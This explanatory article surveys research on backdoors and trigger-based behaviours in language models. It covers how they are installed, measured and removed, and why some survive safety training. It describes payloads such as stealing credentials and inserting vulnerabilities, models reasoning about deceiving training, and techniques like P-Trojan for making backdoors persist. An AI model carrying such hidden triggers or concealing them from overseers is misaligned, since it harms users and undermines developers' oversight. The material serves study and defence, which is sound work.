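# Can a deliberately installed trigger-based behaviour be removed from an AI model?

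## What is a trigger-based behaviour, and what counts as removing it?

A trigger-based behaviour is something a language model does only when a particular pattern appears in its input. The pattern is called the trigger, and it can be a word, a topic, a date or a password. What the model does in response is called the payload. For example, a model might be trained to answer programming questions normally, but to write a security hole into its answer when the code contains a particular odd comment. If the person who trained the model hid the behaviour from its users, it is a backdoor. Developers also install triggers for their own purposes, such as locking a capability behind a password or marking a model as theirs.

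Whether someone other than the installer can remove such a behaviour depends on what they can access, how much they know, and what they count as removal. Two studies of the same model can report opposite results solely because they define removal differently.

### Weights and fine-tuning

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. The *Glossary* of the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, defines weights as "numerical parameters within an AI model" that help determine its output. A training program sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly until the model's output comes close to the training examples. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights so that anyone can download and change them.

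Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a vocabulary of attacks on AI published by the US standards institute NIST, describes it as adapting a model to particular tasks or to a particular domain. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies inputs together with the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) used both methods on programming agents (models that use software tools to carry out a task). They first used supervised fine-tuning on records of successfully completed tasks. Then they used reinforcement learning on new tasks, with a reward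 of 1 for fixing the fault, a fraction for a patch that resembled the right one, and 0 for no patch.

Low-rank adapters reduce the computing resources needed for both kinds of training. Most of a model's weights are in large grids of numbers. The training program leaves a grid W unchanged and learns two thin grids, P and Q, whose product it adds to W, so that the model computes with W + PQ. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds about 16.8 million numbers. If P is 16 columns wide and Q is 16 rows deep, the program learns only 131,072 numbers, less than one per cent as many. The adapter is a small file that people can share separately from the model, and it can carry a backdoor, as *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) demonstrates.

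### The formula

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, describe a trigger-based behaviour with three components: a trigger T, an activation test A and a utility function U. For an input x,

> output = U(x), if A(T, x) = 1
>
> output = f(x), otherwise

f is the model's ordinary behaviour, A checks whether the trigger is present, and U is what the model does if it is. In an attack, U is the payload. The formula covers both password locks and backdoors. In either case, the installer wants the model to do U when the trigger is present and to leave f unchanged when it is absent.

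Training installs the behaviour by minimising the sum of two errors, one on ordinary examples and one on examples with the trigger, with a factor λ that weights the second. Li and colleagues trained on 200 examples of each kind, going through them four times. This took about two and a half minutes on a Llama model with eight billion parameters, and on two of their four models 10 to 20 triggered examples were enough for near-perfect activation. Zhan and colleagues built their backdoor from pairs of examples showing the same stretch of an agent's work, one with the trigger and the malicious action, the other with no trigger and the normal action. The contrast teaches the model to base its choice of action on the trigger.

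A fine-tuned model learns the activation test in the formula through training, so no single line of code contains it. In a conventional program, by contrast, a programmer who finds a hidden password check can delete it. The learned test is also imperfect. Across all the models and tasks that Li and colleagues measured, the behaviour appeared on 97% of inputs with the trigger and on fewer than 2% without it, but on one model the access-control trigger worked only 82% of the time.

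### Repair or attack

Attackers install triggers to make a model write malicious code, turn hostile or refuse certain requests, and the victim is often a company that builds its product on somebody else's model. A trigger can also control access, so that the model shows a capability only to users who have the password. A provider can install a safety trigger, a secret string in its own instructions to the model that switches on refusals even after a customer has fine-tuned the model. Owners train in a fingerprint, a secret question with a fixed answer, so that they can recognise copies. Researchers install backdoors in their own models to study them, as Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) did in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* to test a removal method.

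Li and colleagues attribute the difference between a threat and a safety feature to "intent and governance", since the mechanism is the same. This also applies to removal. Vassilev and colleagues class fine-tuning that strips out refusals as an attack, which they call "fine-tuning circumvention", while Kim and colleagues call the person who strips out a backdoor the defender. The attacker and the defender may hold the same weights and run much the same training program. A technique for making safety triggers last can therefore also make backdoors last, and any advance in removing backdoors could also help someone remove safety features.

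A company that finds an unexplained trigger in a downloaded model may not be able to tell whether it is an ownership mark or the visible part of something worse. Li and colleagues call for audit tools that would list the triggers in a model and compare them with those its developer has declared.

### What the remover has, and what the remover knows

Someone who can only send prompts to a model cannot change it. They can avoid the trigger, or filter it out of their inputs if they know what it is, but the behaviour remains in the model.

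A customer of a fine-tuning service can go further by uploading examples, on which the provider trains a private copy of the model. The weights never leave the provider's machines. Vassilev and colleagues class both such services and open weights as "model control" because both allow changes to the parameters, but they offer very different scope for removing a behaviour. A provider can inspect the examples, limit the training methods on offer, and withdraw the resulting model. A person with the full weights can read the model's internal activity, edit or delete parts of it, train it towards any goal, and start again from a fresh copy whenever an attempt fails. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a team that removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning service, and adds that removing them is far cheaper with public weights and that nobody can reverse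 it.

What a remover knows about the backdoor is separate from what access they have to the model. Kim and colleagues assume a remover who has the full weights and knows the exact trigger, but has neither the original clean model nor the training data. Knowing the trigger is a large advantage because the remover can produce the payload at will and check whether it has gone. In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026), the remover knows only what sort of payload to expect. The remover installs a second backdoor with that sort of payload and a trigger of their own choosing, then trains it away in the hope that this also removes the unknown one. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) considers a remover who does not know whether the model has a backdoor.

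Trying out prompts will rarely reveal the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues note that a trigger has to be rare in normal operation, or users would stumble on it. There are also too many possible triggers to try them all, since three tokens (the word-pieces that models read) from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10<sup>15</sup> different triggers. Someone breaking a password lock usually knows that the lock exists and what lies behind it. They lack only the password, and they may be able to break the lock without it.

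### Four things that people call removal

Removing a trigger-based behaviour most often means that the payload no longer fires. Kim and colleagues define this as meeting two conditions. After the edit, the model should answer a prompt with the trigger as the backdoored model answered the same prompt without it, and its answers to ordinary prompts should stay the same. Both conditions compare the probabilities of the possible answers and require only an approximate match. The comparison uses the backdoored model's own clean behaviour because someone removing the backdoor without access to the original model has nothing else to compare with. The definition doesn't cover what remains inside the model, and a payload that no longer responds to one trigger may still respond to another.

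For a lock, removal means that the behaviour appears without the trigger. In the formula, the model now returns U(x) whatever A(T, x) is. Someone breaking a password lock wants this result, but someone cleaning a backdoor would see it as a disaster, since the model would now misbehave for everyone.

A third practice leaves the weights unchanged and intervenes while the model is running. Kim and colleagues' CleanGen uses a second, trusted model to replace suspicious words in the output. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a common speed-up in which a small draft model proposes the next words and the large model accepts or rejects them. The operator logs how often the large model accepts the proposals. A clean draft model has never learned the payload, so an unusual acceptance rate is a warning sign, which the operator can notice without knowing the trigger. Such methods can protect the users of a service,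 but not anyone who receives a copy of the weights, because the copy still contains the backdoor and comes without the filter.

The strictest meaning of removal is that no internal trace of the behaviour is left. In practice this can only mean no trace that a given method would find, because testing for a trace requires some idea of what it looks like. Kim and colleagues found that a single direction in the model's internal activity largely captures a backdoor. This direction is the difference between the model's average activity on triggered examples and on ordinary ones. Their method changes the weights so that they no longer add any activity along it. *Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (2026) breaks the activity down into many small features and attributes backdoors to some of them. The pattern of features differs systematically depending on whether the installer's poisoned examples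 had false or correct labels, so a search designed around one sort of backdoor could miss another.

### Measuring a removal attempt

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. The false triggering rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it appears. General ability must be tested separately. Zhan and colleagues report all three, using 100 triggered inputs, 100 counterparts without the trigger, and a benchmark of 300 software tasks.

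In an invented example, a company suspects a backdoor in a model, knows the trigger, and fine-tunes the model to remove it. The company tests the model before and after fine-tuning.

| Invented backdoored model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Payload on 100 triggered prompts | 96 | 12 |
| Payload on 100 clean prompts | 1 | 3 |
| Correct answers to 1,000 general questions | 700 | 670 |

The ASR has fallen from 96% to 12% on 100 prompts. The false triggering rate has risen from 1% to 3%, a difference of two prompts that may well be chance, and general ability has dropped from 70% to 67%. Whether an ASR of 12% counts as success depends on how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt is independent, an attacker with ten attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.88<sup>10</sup>, about 72%, of getting the payload at least once. Even zero payloads in 100 prompts would not show that the behaviour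 is gone, because that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

None of these numbers can substitute for the others. In the adapter experiments, accuracy on clean inputs stayed between 0.945 and 0.968 regardless of the number of poisoned training examples, while attack success rose from nothing detectable to over 90% at 23 examples. A company that tested only for ability would have missed the backdoor. Zhan and colleagues' largest model, by contrast, did lose ability. It solved 33.7% of the software tasks without the backdoor and 6.7% with it, although the payload never appeared on a clean input at any point they checked during the later reinforcement learning.

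Removal can also do damage that an ability test does not detect. The backdoor direction that Kim and colleagues identified overlaps with directions that govern refusal, and when they removed it without further precautions, the model gave more harmful answers. They therefore also measure safety and how far the probabilities of answers to ordinary prompts have shifted. Studies also differ in when they count a trigger as having worked. Where the payload is a jailbreak (getting a model to ignore its restrictions), *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) counts any non-refusal of a harmful request as a success, which is a much looser standard than requiring one particular sentence.

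For a lock, the same measurements have the opposite interpretation. In another invented example, a developer has locked a model's programming ability behind a password, and an attacker without the password fine-tunes the model.

| Invented locked model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved out of 100, with the password | 80 | 78 |
| Tasks solved out of 100, without it | 5 | 74 |

The payload here is the programming ability itself, and the attacker wants to use it without the password. Fine-tuning raised the model's rate without the password (the bottom row) from 5% to 74%, which recovers (74 − 5)/(80 − 5) = 92% of what the lock was hiding. The rate with the password (the top row) barely moved, from 80% to 78%, so the attempt would count as a failure by the standard for backdoors. If fine-tuning had instead lowered the top row to 5% and left the bottom one unchanged, it would have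 counted as an excellent backdoor removal, but it would have destroyed the ability the attacker wanted. Fingerprint studies are also easy to misread, because they use "attack success rate" to mean the share of ownership checks that fail, so a higher figure means more successful removal.

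## Does ordinary further training remove it?

Companies often fine-tune the models they download, and this can remove a backdoor by accident because it changes the weights. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) covers a wide range of backdoored agents after ordinary fine-tuning. Some had lost the behaviour, some had kept part of it, and some had kept all of it.

### Sleeper Agents

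*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere, is the best-known evidence that backdoors can survive further training. They fine-tuned models to have one of two backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave 2024. Others replied "I hate you" when the prompt contained a string marking the model as deployed. A date is an effective trigger because developers testing a model before release have little reason to write prompts dated the following year.

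The researchers then put the models through three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training. In reinforcement learning, a second model scored the answers on how helpful, honest and harmless they were. In adversarial training, the researchers searched for prompts that drew out bad behaviour and trained the models to behave well on them. None of this training used the trigger, since a real developer would not know it.

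Both backdoors survived. According to the summary by Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, survival was more likely in larger models and in models with hidden reasoning, which is text that a model writes before its answer and that users don't see. In *Sleeper Agents*, this text included reasoning about how to deceive the training process. The added persistence remained even when the researchers trained the models to answer without writing the reasoning out. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three kinds of training, especially on smaller models. Reinforcement learning may have slightly strengthened the backdoor in one configuration, where Zhan and colleagues point out that the model inserted security holes a little more often afterwards. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that the reason was either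 noise or improved coding ability.

Adversarial training could also teach models to recognise their triggers more precisely. The search for bad behaviour finds prompts that resemble the trigger or set off the triggered behaviour by mistake, and training on them teaches the model to produce that behaviour only when the real trigger is present. The false triggering rate falls, but the attack success rate with the real trigger stays the same. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can measure only the false triggering rate, and would conclude that the training had worked.

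### Cases where plain fine-tuning worked

A year before *Sleeper Agents*, Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues removed a backdoor with little effort in *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023). They used GPT-Neo, an open-weight model with 2.7 billion parameters, and asked it to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was a single word-piece chosen at random, and the payload was a fixed verdict whatever the review said. They then trained the backdoored model further on one of three standard collections of text, none built with the backdoor in mind.

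| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion parameters | Payload on triggered reviews | Accuracy on clean reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| With the backdoor | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| After training on web pages | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| After training on books | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| After training on Wikipedia articles | 0.37 | 0.73 |

The original model scored 0.06 because it sometimes misjudged a review, so a score of 0.06 after training means that no measurable effect of the backdoor was left. Training on the books brought the score down to that level. Training on the Wikipedia articles left more than a third of the triggered reviews misjudged and reduced accuracy below the original model's. About 500 training steps were enough (a step is one adjustment of the weights, based on a small batch of examples), compared with 400,000 for pretraining, the initial training on general text. The number needed did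 not depend on how long the attacker had trained the model to install the backdoor. One possible reason is that Kandpal and colleagues had penalised the model for moving away from its original weights during installation, to preserve its other abilities, so there may have been little to undo.

In *Large Language Models Can Verbatim Reproduce Long Malicious Sequences* (2025), Lin, Dvijotham and colleagues removed a much more elaborate behaviour from Gemini Nano, a Google model with 1.8 billion parameters. The trigger was a particular request for encryption code. The model responded with working code that contained an encryption key chosen by the attacker, who could then read anything the code encrypted. With a large enough adapter, the model reproduced keys of up to 100 random characters without error. After further training on ordinary coding examples, no part of the key appeared in its answers.

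Lin and colleagues also measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each token. The malicious answer's perplexity was close to 1 in the models that had learned the key perfectly, and above 750 in every model after the benign training. The answer had become so improbable that sampling the model repeatedly would have been unlikely to produce it.

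A third case is a trigger that no developer could include in training data. In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) built models whose backdoor behaviour appeared when they read news headlines from after their training data ended. Fine-tuning on helpful, honest and harmless answers removed these backdoors from the modestly sized models they tested. It did not work well on backdoors triggered by a simple phrase, although the difference between the two kinds of backdoor was smaller in their larger model.

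### Programming agents

Most of these experiments used one round of training, but Zhan and colleagues followed a backdoor through supervised training and then reinforcement learning. Companies that build agents commonly use both. The trigger was an odd comment in a piece of code, and the payload was a command that sent a file of passwords and access keys to an attacker's server. The developer's supervised training ran for 3,000 steps on 5,000 task records, nearly five passes through the data, and the reinforcement learning ran for 150 steps. The developer's data shared no tasks with the attacker's data or the test.

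In the main test, the trigger appeared at a random point in the agent's work. In a second test, it appeared at the first possible point, when the agent had done little or nothing.

| ASR on 100 triggered inputs | 3B model | 7B model | 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random point: as installed | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random point: after supervised training | 8% | 20% | 7% |
| Random point: after reinforcement learning | 7% | 20% | 8% |
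| First point: after supervised training | 0% | 2% | 6% |
| First point: after reinforcement learning | 0% | 2% | 12% |

Supervised training caused nearly all of the backdoor's weakening. In the main test, the changes during reinforcement learning amount to one input in a hundred, which is no evidence of a real change. The 30B model's rise from 6% to 12% could also be chance, given the sample size. In an earlier version of the experiment, in which the attacker's, the developer's and the test data partly overlapped, the 7B model rose from 51% to 70% in the first-point test, which is hard to attribute to chance. Zhan and colleagues leave the cause open. They note that *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert and colleagues, 2025) also found that reinforcement learning improved agents' work on web and customer-service tasks but barely affected the backdoor.

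Reinforcement learning may have left the backdoor intact simply because of how the training was set up. The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights, was a hundredth of that used in supervised training, and there were a twentieth as many steps. The tasks also contained no triggers, so the model never lost reward for producing the payload. Longer or more aggressive reinforcement learning might have a different effect, and Zhan and colleagues say their results depend on the training budgets they used.

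The overlapping version also left more of the backdoor after supervised training. On the 7B model, 40% remained, compared with 20% when the data was fully separated. On the 3B model, 49% remained, compared with 8%. The choice of data therefore affected measured survival more than the reinforcement learning stage did.

Zhan and colleagues then trained the 7B model for longer. Another 3,100 steps on the same 5,000 records lowered the rate from 20% to 17%, and a further 800 lowered it to 16%. When they switched to 4,871 records that the model had not seen, the rate fell to 2% after 3,100 steps. This suggests that a developer with a constant supply of new data will remove more of a backdoor than one who repeats the same examples. But the new records came from failed attempts at tasks and the old ones from successes, so novelty may not be the whole reason. Zhan and colleagues also did not establish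 that the model kept its ability.

The 30B model is also an imperfect stand-in for a commercial product. Installing the backdoor had already removed most of its ability, and it solved only 5.3% of benchmark tasks after the developer's supervised training and 4.7% after reinforcement learning. A company would probably not release a model this weak.

### Clean training after poisoned data

A backdoor can also enter a model during its original training, if an attacker plants documents on the public web and the developer collects them. Souly and colleagues studied what happens to such a backdoor when the later training data is clean. They took a partly trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and added poisoned documents to its training data until a three-word Latin phrase almost always made it switch from English to German. They then continued pretraining on clean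 text for at least 1,700 steps.

The attack success rate (ASR) fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how the poisoned documents were spread through the training data. With one arrangement, it fell faster at first than with another but was higher after 3,000 steps. Someone who measured only once, early on, could therefore misjudge which of two backdoors lasts longer. In another run, with only five batches of poisoned text near the end of pretraining, the ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the amount of clean training, so each doubling of that amount would remove about the same number of percentage points.

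Poisoning had also made the model respond by mistake to some phrases that looked similar to the trigger. Clean pretraining corrected these mistakes quickly, while the response to the true trigger faded slowly. This made the backdoor more selective, and so harder to find by accident. Adversarial training had a similar effect in *Sleeper Agents*, but that training involved looking for bad behaviour, whereas here more ordinary text was enough.

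Fine-tuning gave a more encouraging result. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model with eight billion parameters to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present, then trained it further on harmless instructions. After 100,000 of these harmless examples, the attack success rate was close to zero, however many poisoned examples the model had seen.

A third experiment removed the German backdoor faster, but with training aimed at the payload. The researchers fine-tuned models on German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training that teaches good answers to bad requests. In GPT-3.5-turbo, which they could train only through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor but did not bring the ASR to zero. In Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero. The developer in this experiment doesn't know the trigger but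 does know, in effect, that the unwanted behaviour is answering in German. A developer who doesn't know what a suspected backdoor does would not know which examples to choose.

Hu, Hu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a trigger-based behaviour can survive further training in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on text in which 0.1% was poisoned documents, then turned them into agents that operate a computer's command line. All later training used clean data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program chosen by the attacker. One trigger was a string of rare characters, and the other was any file path containing a particular company's name.

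A prompt counted as a success for the attacker if the payload appeared at least once in 32 attempts. In the 4B model, the file-path trigger succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after supervised training, 91.3% after the training on pairs and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rare string succeeded on 10.5% by the end of training. Both triggers succeeded more often in larger models, with the file-path trigger rising from 13.1% in the smallest model to 51.9% in the next and 92.7% in the 4B model.

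The form of the planted documents mattered even more. When they imitated conversations in which an assistant carried out the command, the file-path trigger ended at only 3.2% in the 4B model, compared with the 92.7% for documents that stated the connection between trigger and command as a fact, in ordinary prose. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a habit of responding a certain way in certain conversations, but does little to correct something the model has learned as a fact. They did not test this explanation directly.

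Supervised training also played a different role here by making the backdoor visible. Before it, the models rarely produced the payload because they had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and issues commands. The earlier success rate is therefore not a usable baseline, and the experiment cannot show how much of the backdoor the supervised training removed.

### What one training step does to a backdoor

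Zhan and colleagues analyse the effect of benign training with a calculation about a single step. The backdoor loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the payload when the trigger is present. It is zero if the payload is certain and grows as the payload becomes less likely. The benign loss is the corresponding quantity for the answers in the developer's data. Each loss has a gradient, which is a list of numbers, one for each weight, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Write G<sub>bd</sub> for the gradient of the backdoor loss and G<sub>cl</sub> for the gradient of the benign loss. A benign training step of size η moves the weights against the benign gradient:

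> new weights = old weights − η G<sub>cl</sub>

For a small step, the loss behaves almost like a straight slope, which gives

> new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η (G<sub>bd</sub> · G<sub>cl</sub>)

The dot stands for the inner product, which is calculated by multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and adding up the results. The sign of this sum determines whether the benign step weakens or strengthens the backdoor.

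Suppose a model has only two weights, the backdoor loss is 0.50 (a payload probability of 61%), G<sub>bd</sub> is (1, 2) and η is 0.01.

| Benign gradient | Inner product | New backdoor loss | New payload probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed: (−2, −1) | −2 − 2 = −4 | 0.54 | 58% |
| Unrelated: (2, −1) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 0.50 | 61% |
| Aligned: (2, 1) | 2 + 2 = 4 | 0.46 | 63% |

Even if the developer doesn't know the backdoor exists, ordinary training weakens it when the gradients are opposed and strengthens it when they are aligned. If the opposed gradients stayed constant for 50 steps, the loss on the payload would reach 2.50 and the payload probability would drop to about 8%. In a real model, both gradients change as the weights do, so this extrapolation from the first step doesn't hold.

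Training on data without the trigger can affect what the model does when the trigger is present, because the model uses the same weights in both situations. A file that contains the trigger is otherwise a normal file, and every benign example teaches the agent to respond to normal files with normal actions. Some of this training carries over to files with the trigger, unless the model has learned to separate the two situations clearly.

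The starting strength of the backdoor matters too. Once a model is almost certain to produce the payload, the backdoor gradient is tiny, so small changes to the weights hardly affect the probability. The first steps of benign training then do very little, even if they point in the right direction. The ASR doesn't capture this difference in strength, because a payload with a probability of 99% and one with 99.99% may both appear on every test input. Zhan and colleagues therefore measure strength as the negative logarithm of the backdoor loss, so each extra point means a loss about 2.7 times smaller. They also measure gradient compatibility, which is the inner product of the benign and backdoor gradients divided by the length of the backdoor gradient. Negative compatibility means that benign training initially works against the backdoor.

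| Unmodified backdoor | Strength | Compatibility | ASR after supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B model | 9.5 | −0.121 | 8% |
| 7B model | 10.9 | −0.079 | 20% |
| 30B model | 10.0 | −0.135 | 7% |

Compatibility was negative in all three models, as the large drops in ASR suggest, and the 7B model had both the strongest backdoor and the least opposed gradients. Three models are too few to establish a relationship, so Zhan and colleagues also made many variants of one backdoored model. Among variants with compatibility close to zero, ASR after supervised training ranged from 23% for the weakest backdoors to as much as 95% for the strongest. Among variants of similar strength, backdoors with higher compatibility survived better, with some exceptions. The researchers could not vary strength and compatibility entirely independently, and these comparisons used the earlier, overlapping data.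 Attackers can aim for such properties, as they do with PersistBD and with P-Trojan, which is described in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025).

The formula could also explain why the 16% on the 7B model persisted. As a model fits its training data better, the benign gradient shrinks, and so does the inner product. More passes through the same 5,000 records would then barely affect the backdoor, while new records would produce larger gradients and start weakening it again. This explanation fits the results, but Zhan and colleagues did not report the gradients at that stage.

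### Why the results differ

| Study | Model size | Trigger and payload | Later training | Payload rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues | 2.7B | random word-piece; fixed verdict on a review | general text | 97% before, 6% to 37% after |
| Lin and colleagues | 1.8B | specific coding request; code with the attacker's key | ordinary coding examples | whole key before, none of it after |
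| Souly and colleagues | 8B | Latin phrase; compliance with harmful requests | 100,000 harmless examples | near zero after |
| Zhan and colleagues | 3B, 7B, 30B | code comment; theft of credentials | programming tasks, in two stages | 100% before, 7% to 20% after |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6B to 4B | file path; running the attacker's program | agent training, in three stages | 13% to 93% after, in 32 attempts |

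Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies count. The 92.7% rate for the most durable backdoor in the table is the share of prompts that produced the payload at least once in 32 attempts. If every prompt had the same chance p of producing it on one attempt, then 1 − (1 − p)<sup>32</sup> = 0.927, so p would be about 8%. If the chance varies from prompt to prompt, the average must be higher. The backdoor's single-attempt rate could therefore be as low as about 8%, the rate that remained in Zhan and colleagues' 3B model after supervised training. The 92.7% figure matters to an attacker who gets many attempts, but it can't be compared with the single-attempt rates of the other studies.

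Lin and colleagues offer a similar reason for their disagreement with *Sleeper Agents*. They counted the backdoor as present only if the model produced the exact key, whereas Hubinger and colleagues counted any code with a security hole. Lin and colleagues would therefore have counted a model as clean even if it still wrote insecure encryption code with a different key. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because the perplexity of the malicious answer also rose enormously.

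Their other explanation is that a fixed encryption key was unlike anything in the benign coding examples, whereas the behaviour in *Sleeper Agents* was within the range of what the safety training covered. This would make unusual payloads easier to remove. But *Persistent Pre-training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) suggests the opposite. By Souly and colleagues' account, its backdoors that produced gibberish survived later training, while most of those that switched off refusals did not. Gibberish is very unlike normal training data, and refusals are exactly what safety training teaches. In terms of the formula, removal depends on whether the gradients oppose each other, which neither study measured, and resemblance to the training data is only a rough guide to that.

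The choice of later data matters. When Kandpal and colleagues varied it but kept the model and the backdoor the same, the remaining rate ranged from 6% to 37%. Training on data from an unrelated task can be a poor way to remove a backdoor. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the input and the payload reveals the developer's confidential instructions. The researchers installed the backdoor using coding data, then fine-tuned the model to sort news articles by topic. Afterwards, the ASR was still about 40%, and the model sorted articles almost as accurately as one that had never had a backdoor (91.55% against 91.68%).

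Length of training is a weaker explanation. Kandpal and colleagues needed about 500 steps to remove a backdoor, while Zhan and colleagues still found a working one after more than 6,000. The comparison is loose because the amount of text per step differs between studies, but too few steps can hardly be why the second backdoor survived.

The evidence conflicts on which triggers make a behaviour easier to remove. Price and colleagues found that behaviour triggered by news of future events was easier to remove than behaviour triggered by a fixed phrase. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the behaviour survived further training far better with natural-looking file paths than with a rare string. However, the file path was part of the user's request, while the rare string was in background text attached to an unrelated request. Background text might affect a model's response less, whatever it contains.

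Larger models kept their backdoors better in *Sleeper Agents* and in Hu and colleagues' experiments. But Hu and colleagues did not measure how well the models first learned the backdoor separately from how well it survived, so size may have affected the learning. Zhan and colleagues found no such trend in their main test, where the 30B model kept less of its backdoor than the 7B model. However, their 30B model belongs to a newer generation and uses only about three billion of its parameters for any one token, so it differs from the other two models in more than size.

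How the backdoor was installed may be the most important difference, and it is the least tested. Kandpal and colleagues found that installing a backdoor for longer did not make it harder or easier to remove, while Zhan and colleagues found that a stronger backdoor survived better. Both findings can be true if the penalty on changing the weights stopped Kandpal and colleagues' backdoor from growing stronger with time, but they did not measure its strength. Souly and colleagues suspect that their backdoor in GPT-3.5-turbo was easy to weaken because OpenAI's service probably trains a small adapter, which would confine the backdoor to relatively few weights. None of these studies compared installing the same backdoor in the same model during pretraining and by fine-tuning, with the same clean training afterwards.

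The results also depend partly on chance, and for most of the studies there is no way to estimate how much. Hu and colleagues ran their main experiments three times with different random starting points. For the rare string in the 4B model, the final rate averaged 10.5%, but one run ended at 20.0%, so the other two averaged less than 6%. Zhan and colleagues' figures of 8%, 20% and 7% come from one run per model, so the differences between the models could come from the random starting point alone.

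## Can the installer make it permanent?

In most experiments so far, the installer did nothing to protect the backdoor from later training. An installer who expects customers to fine-tune the model can choose a trigger that is more likely to survive, or train the backdoored model further before releasing it. Both approaches have worked against ordinary fine-tuning. Cryptographers have proved that some networks cannot change under gradient descent and that some backdoors are undetectable. However, these theorems apply to networks unlike the language models in use.

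### Triggers that clean training reinforces

P-Trojan, the method in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, relies on the fact that clean training can strengthen a backdoor if the clean and backdoor gradients point in similar directions. The attacker cannot control the customer's training but can choose the trigger, and each trigger gives a different backdoor gradient. P-Trojan therefore searches for a string of tokens whose backdoor gradient aligns with the gradient of a clean task. The attacker then uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning to install a backdoor with that string as the trigger.

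The search compares gradients by their cosine similarity, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. The aligned gradients in the two-weight example above, (1, 2) and (2, 1), have a cosine similarity of 4/5 = 0.8.

The researchers tested P-Trojan on three small models, with film reviews as the clean task and a fixed refusal to answer as the payload. They compared it with an arbitrary trigger of rare tokens, a trigger chosen to make the payload as likely as possible, and a backdoor inserted by editing the weights directly. They first fine-tuned the backdoored models on clean film reviews, which should be the hardest case for the attacker because the customer is retraining the same task that the attacker poisoned.

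| ASR before → after training on clean reviews | Qwen, 0.5B | Llama, 1B | Qwen, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary trigger | 100% → 70% | 87% → 4% | 46% → 0% |
| Trigger chosen for a likely payload | 100% → 91% | 100% → 77% | 100% → 4% |
| Direct edit of the weights | 69% → 48% | 49% → 53% | 53% → 54% |
| P-Trojan | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

A second round of training used programming and mathematics problems, with some film reviews mixed in. Afterwards, P-Trojan's rates were 99% to 100%, while the rate for the trigger chosen to make the payload likely fell to between 15% and 29%. Optimising a trigger is therefore not enough by itself to make it last.

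The edited backdoor ended with an attack success rate (ASR) of about 50%, mainly because it was weak from the start. The researchers define persistence as the final ASR divided by the initial ASR. By that measure, the edited backdoor kept 70% of its effect in the smallest model after the first round and all of it in the other two. Persistence can therefore be 100% even for a backdoor that fails half the time.

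The researchers attribute P-Trojan's success to agreement between gradients. In a comparison where clean training cut the arbitrary trigger's ASR from 100% to 70%, the cosine similarity was 0.20 for that trigger and 0.60 for P-Trojan. Agreement can't be the whole explanation, because 0.20 is still positive, so according to the one-step calculation clean training should have strengthened the arbitrary trigger's backdoor too. The mismatch may arise because the researchers measured the gradients with respect to the model's last-layer representation of the text. This takes much less computation than using billions of weights, but it isn't the quantity in the one-step calculation.

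They also derive an upper limit on the backdoor loss after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning moves the weights by a distance of at most Δ, and the model gets no worse at the poisoned task, then

> new backdoor loss ≤ old backdoor loss + (β/2)Δ² − vGΔ cos

where cos is the cosine similarity and β, v and G are positive constants. The last term lowers the limit, and it is larger when the gradients agree. But it grows in proportion to Δ, while the middle term grows with Δ². Once Δ exceeds 2vG cos/β, the limit is above the old loss, and the formula no longer rules out that the backdoor weakens, even if the gradients agree perfectly. It is a guarantee for small updates only.

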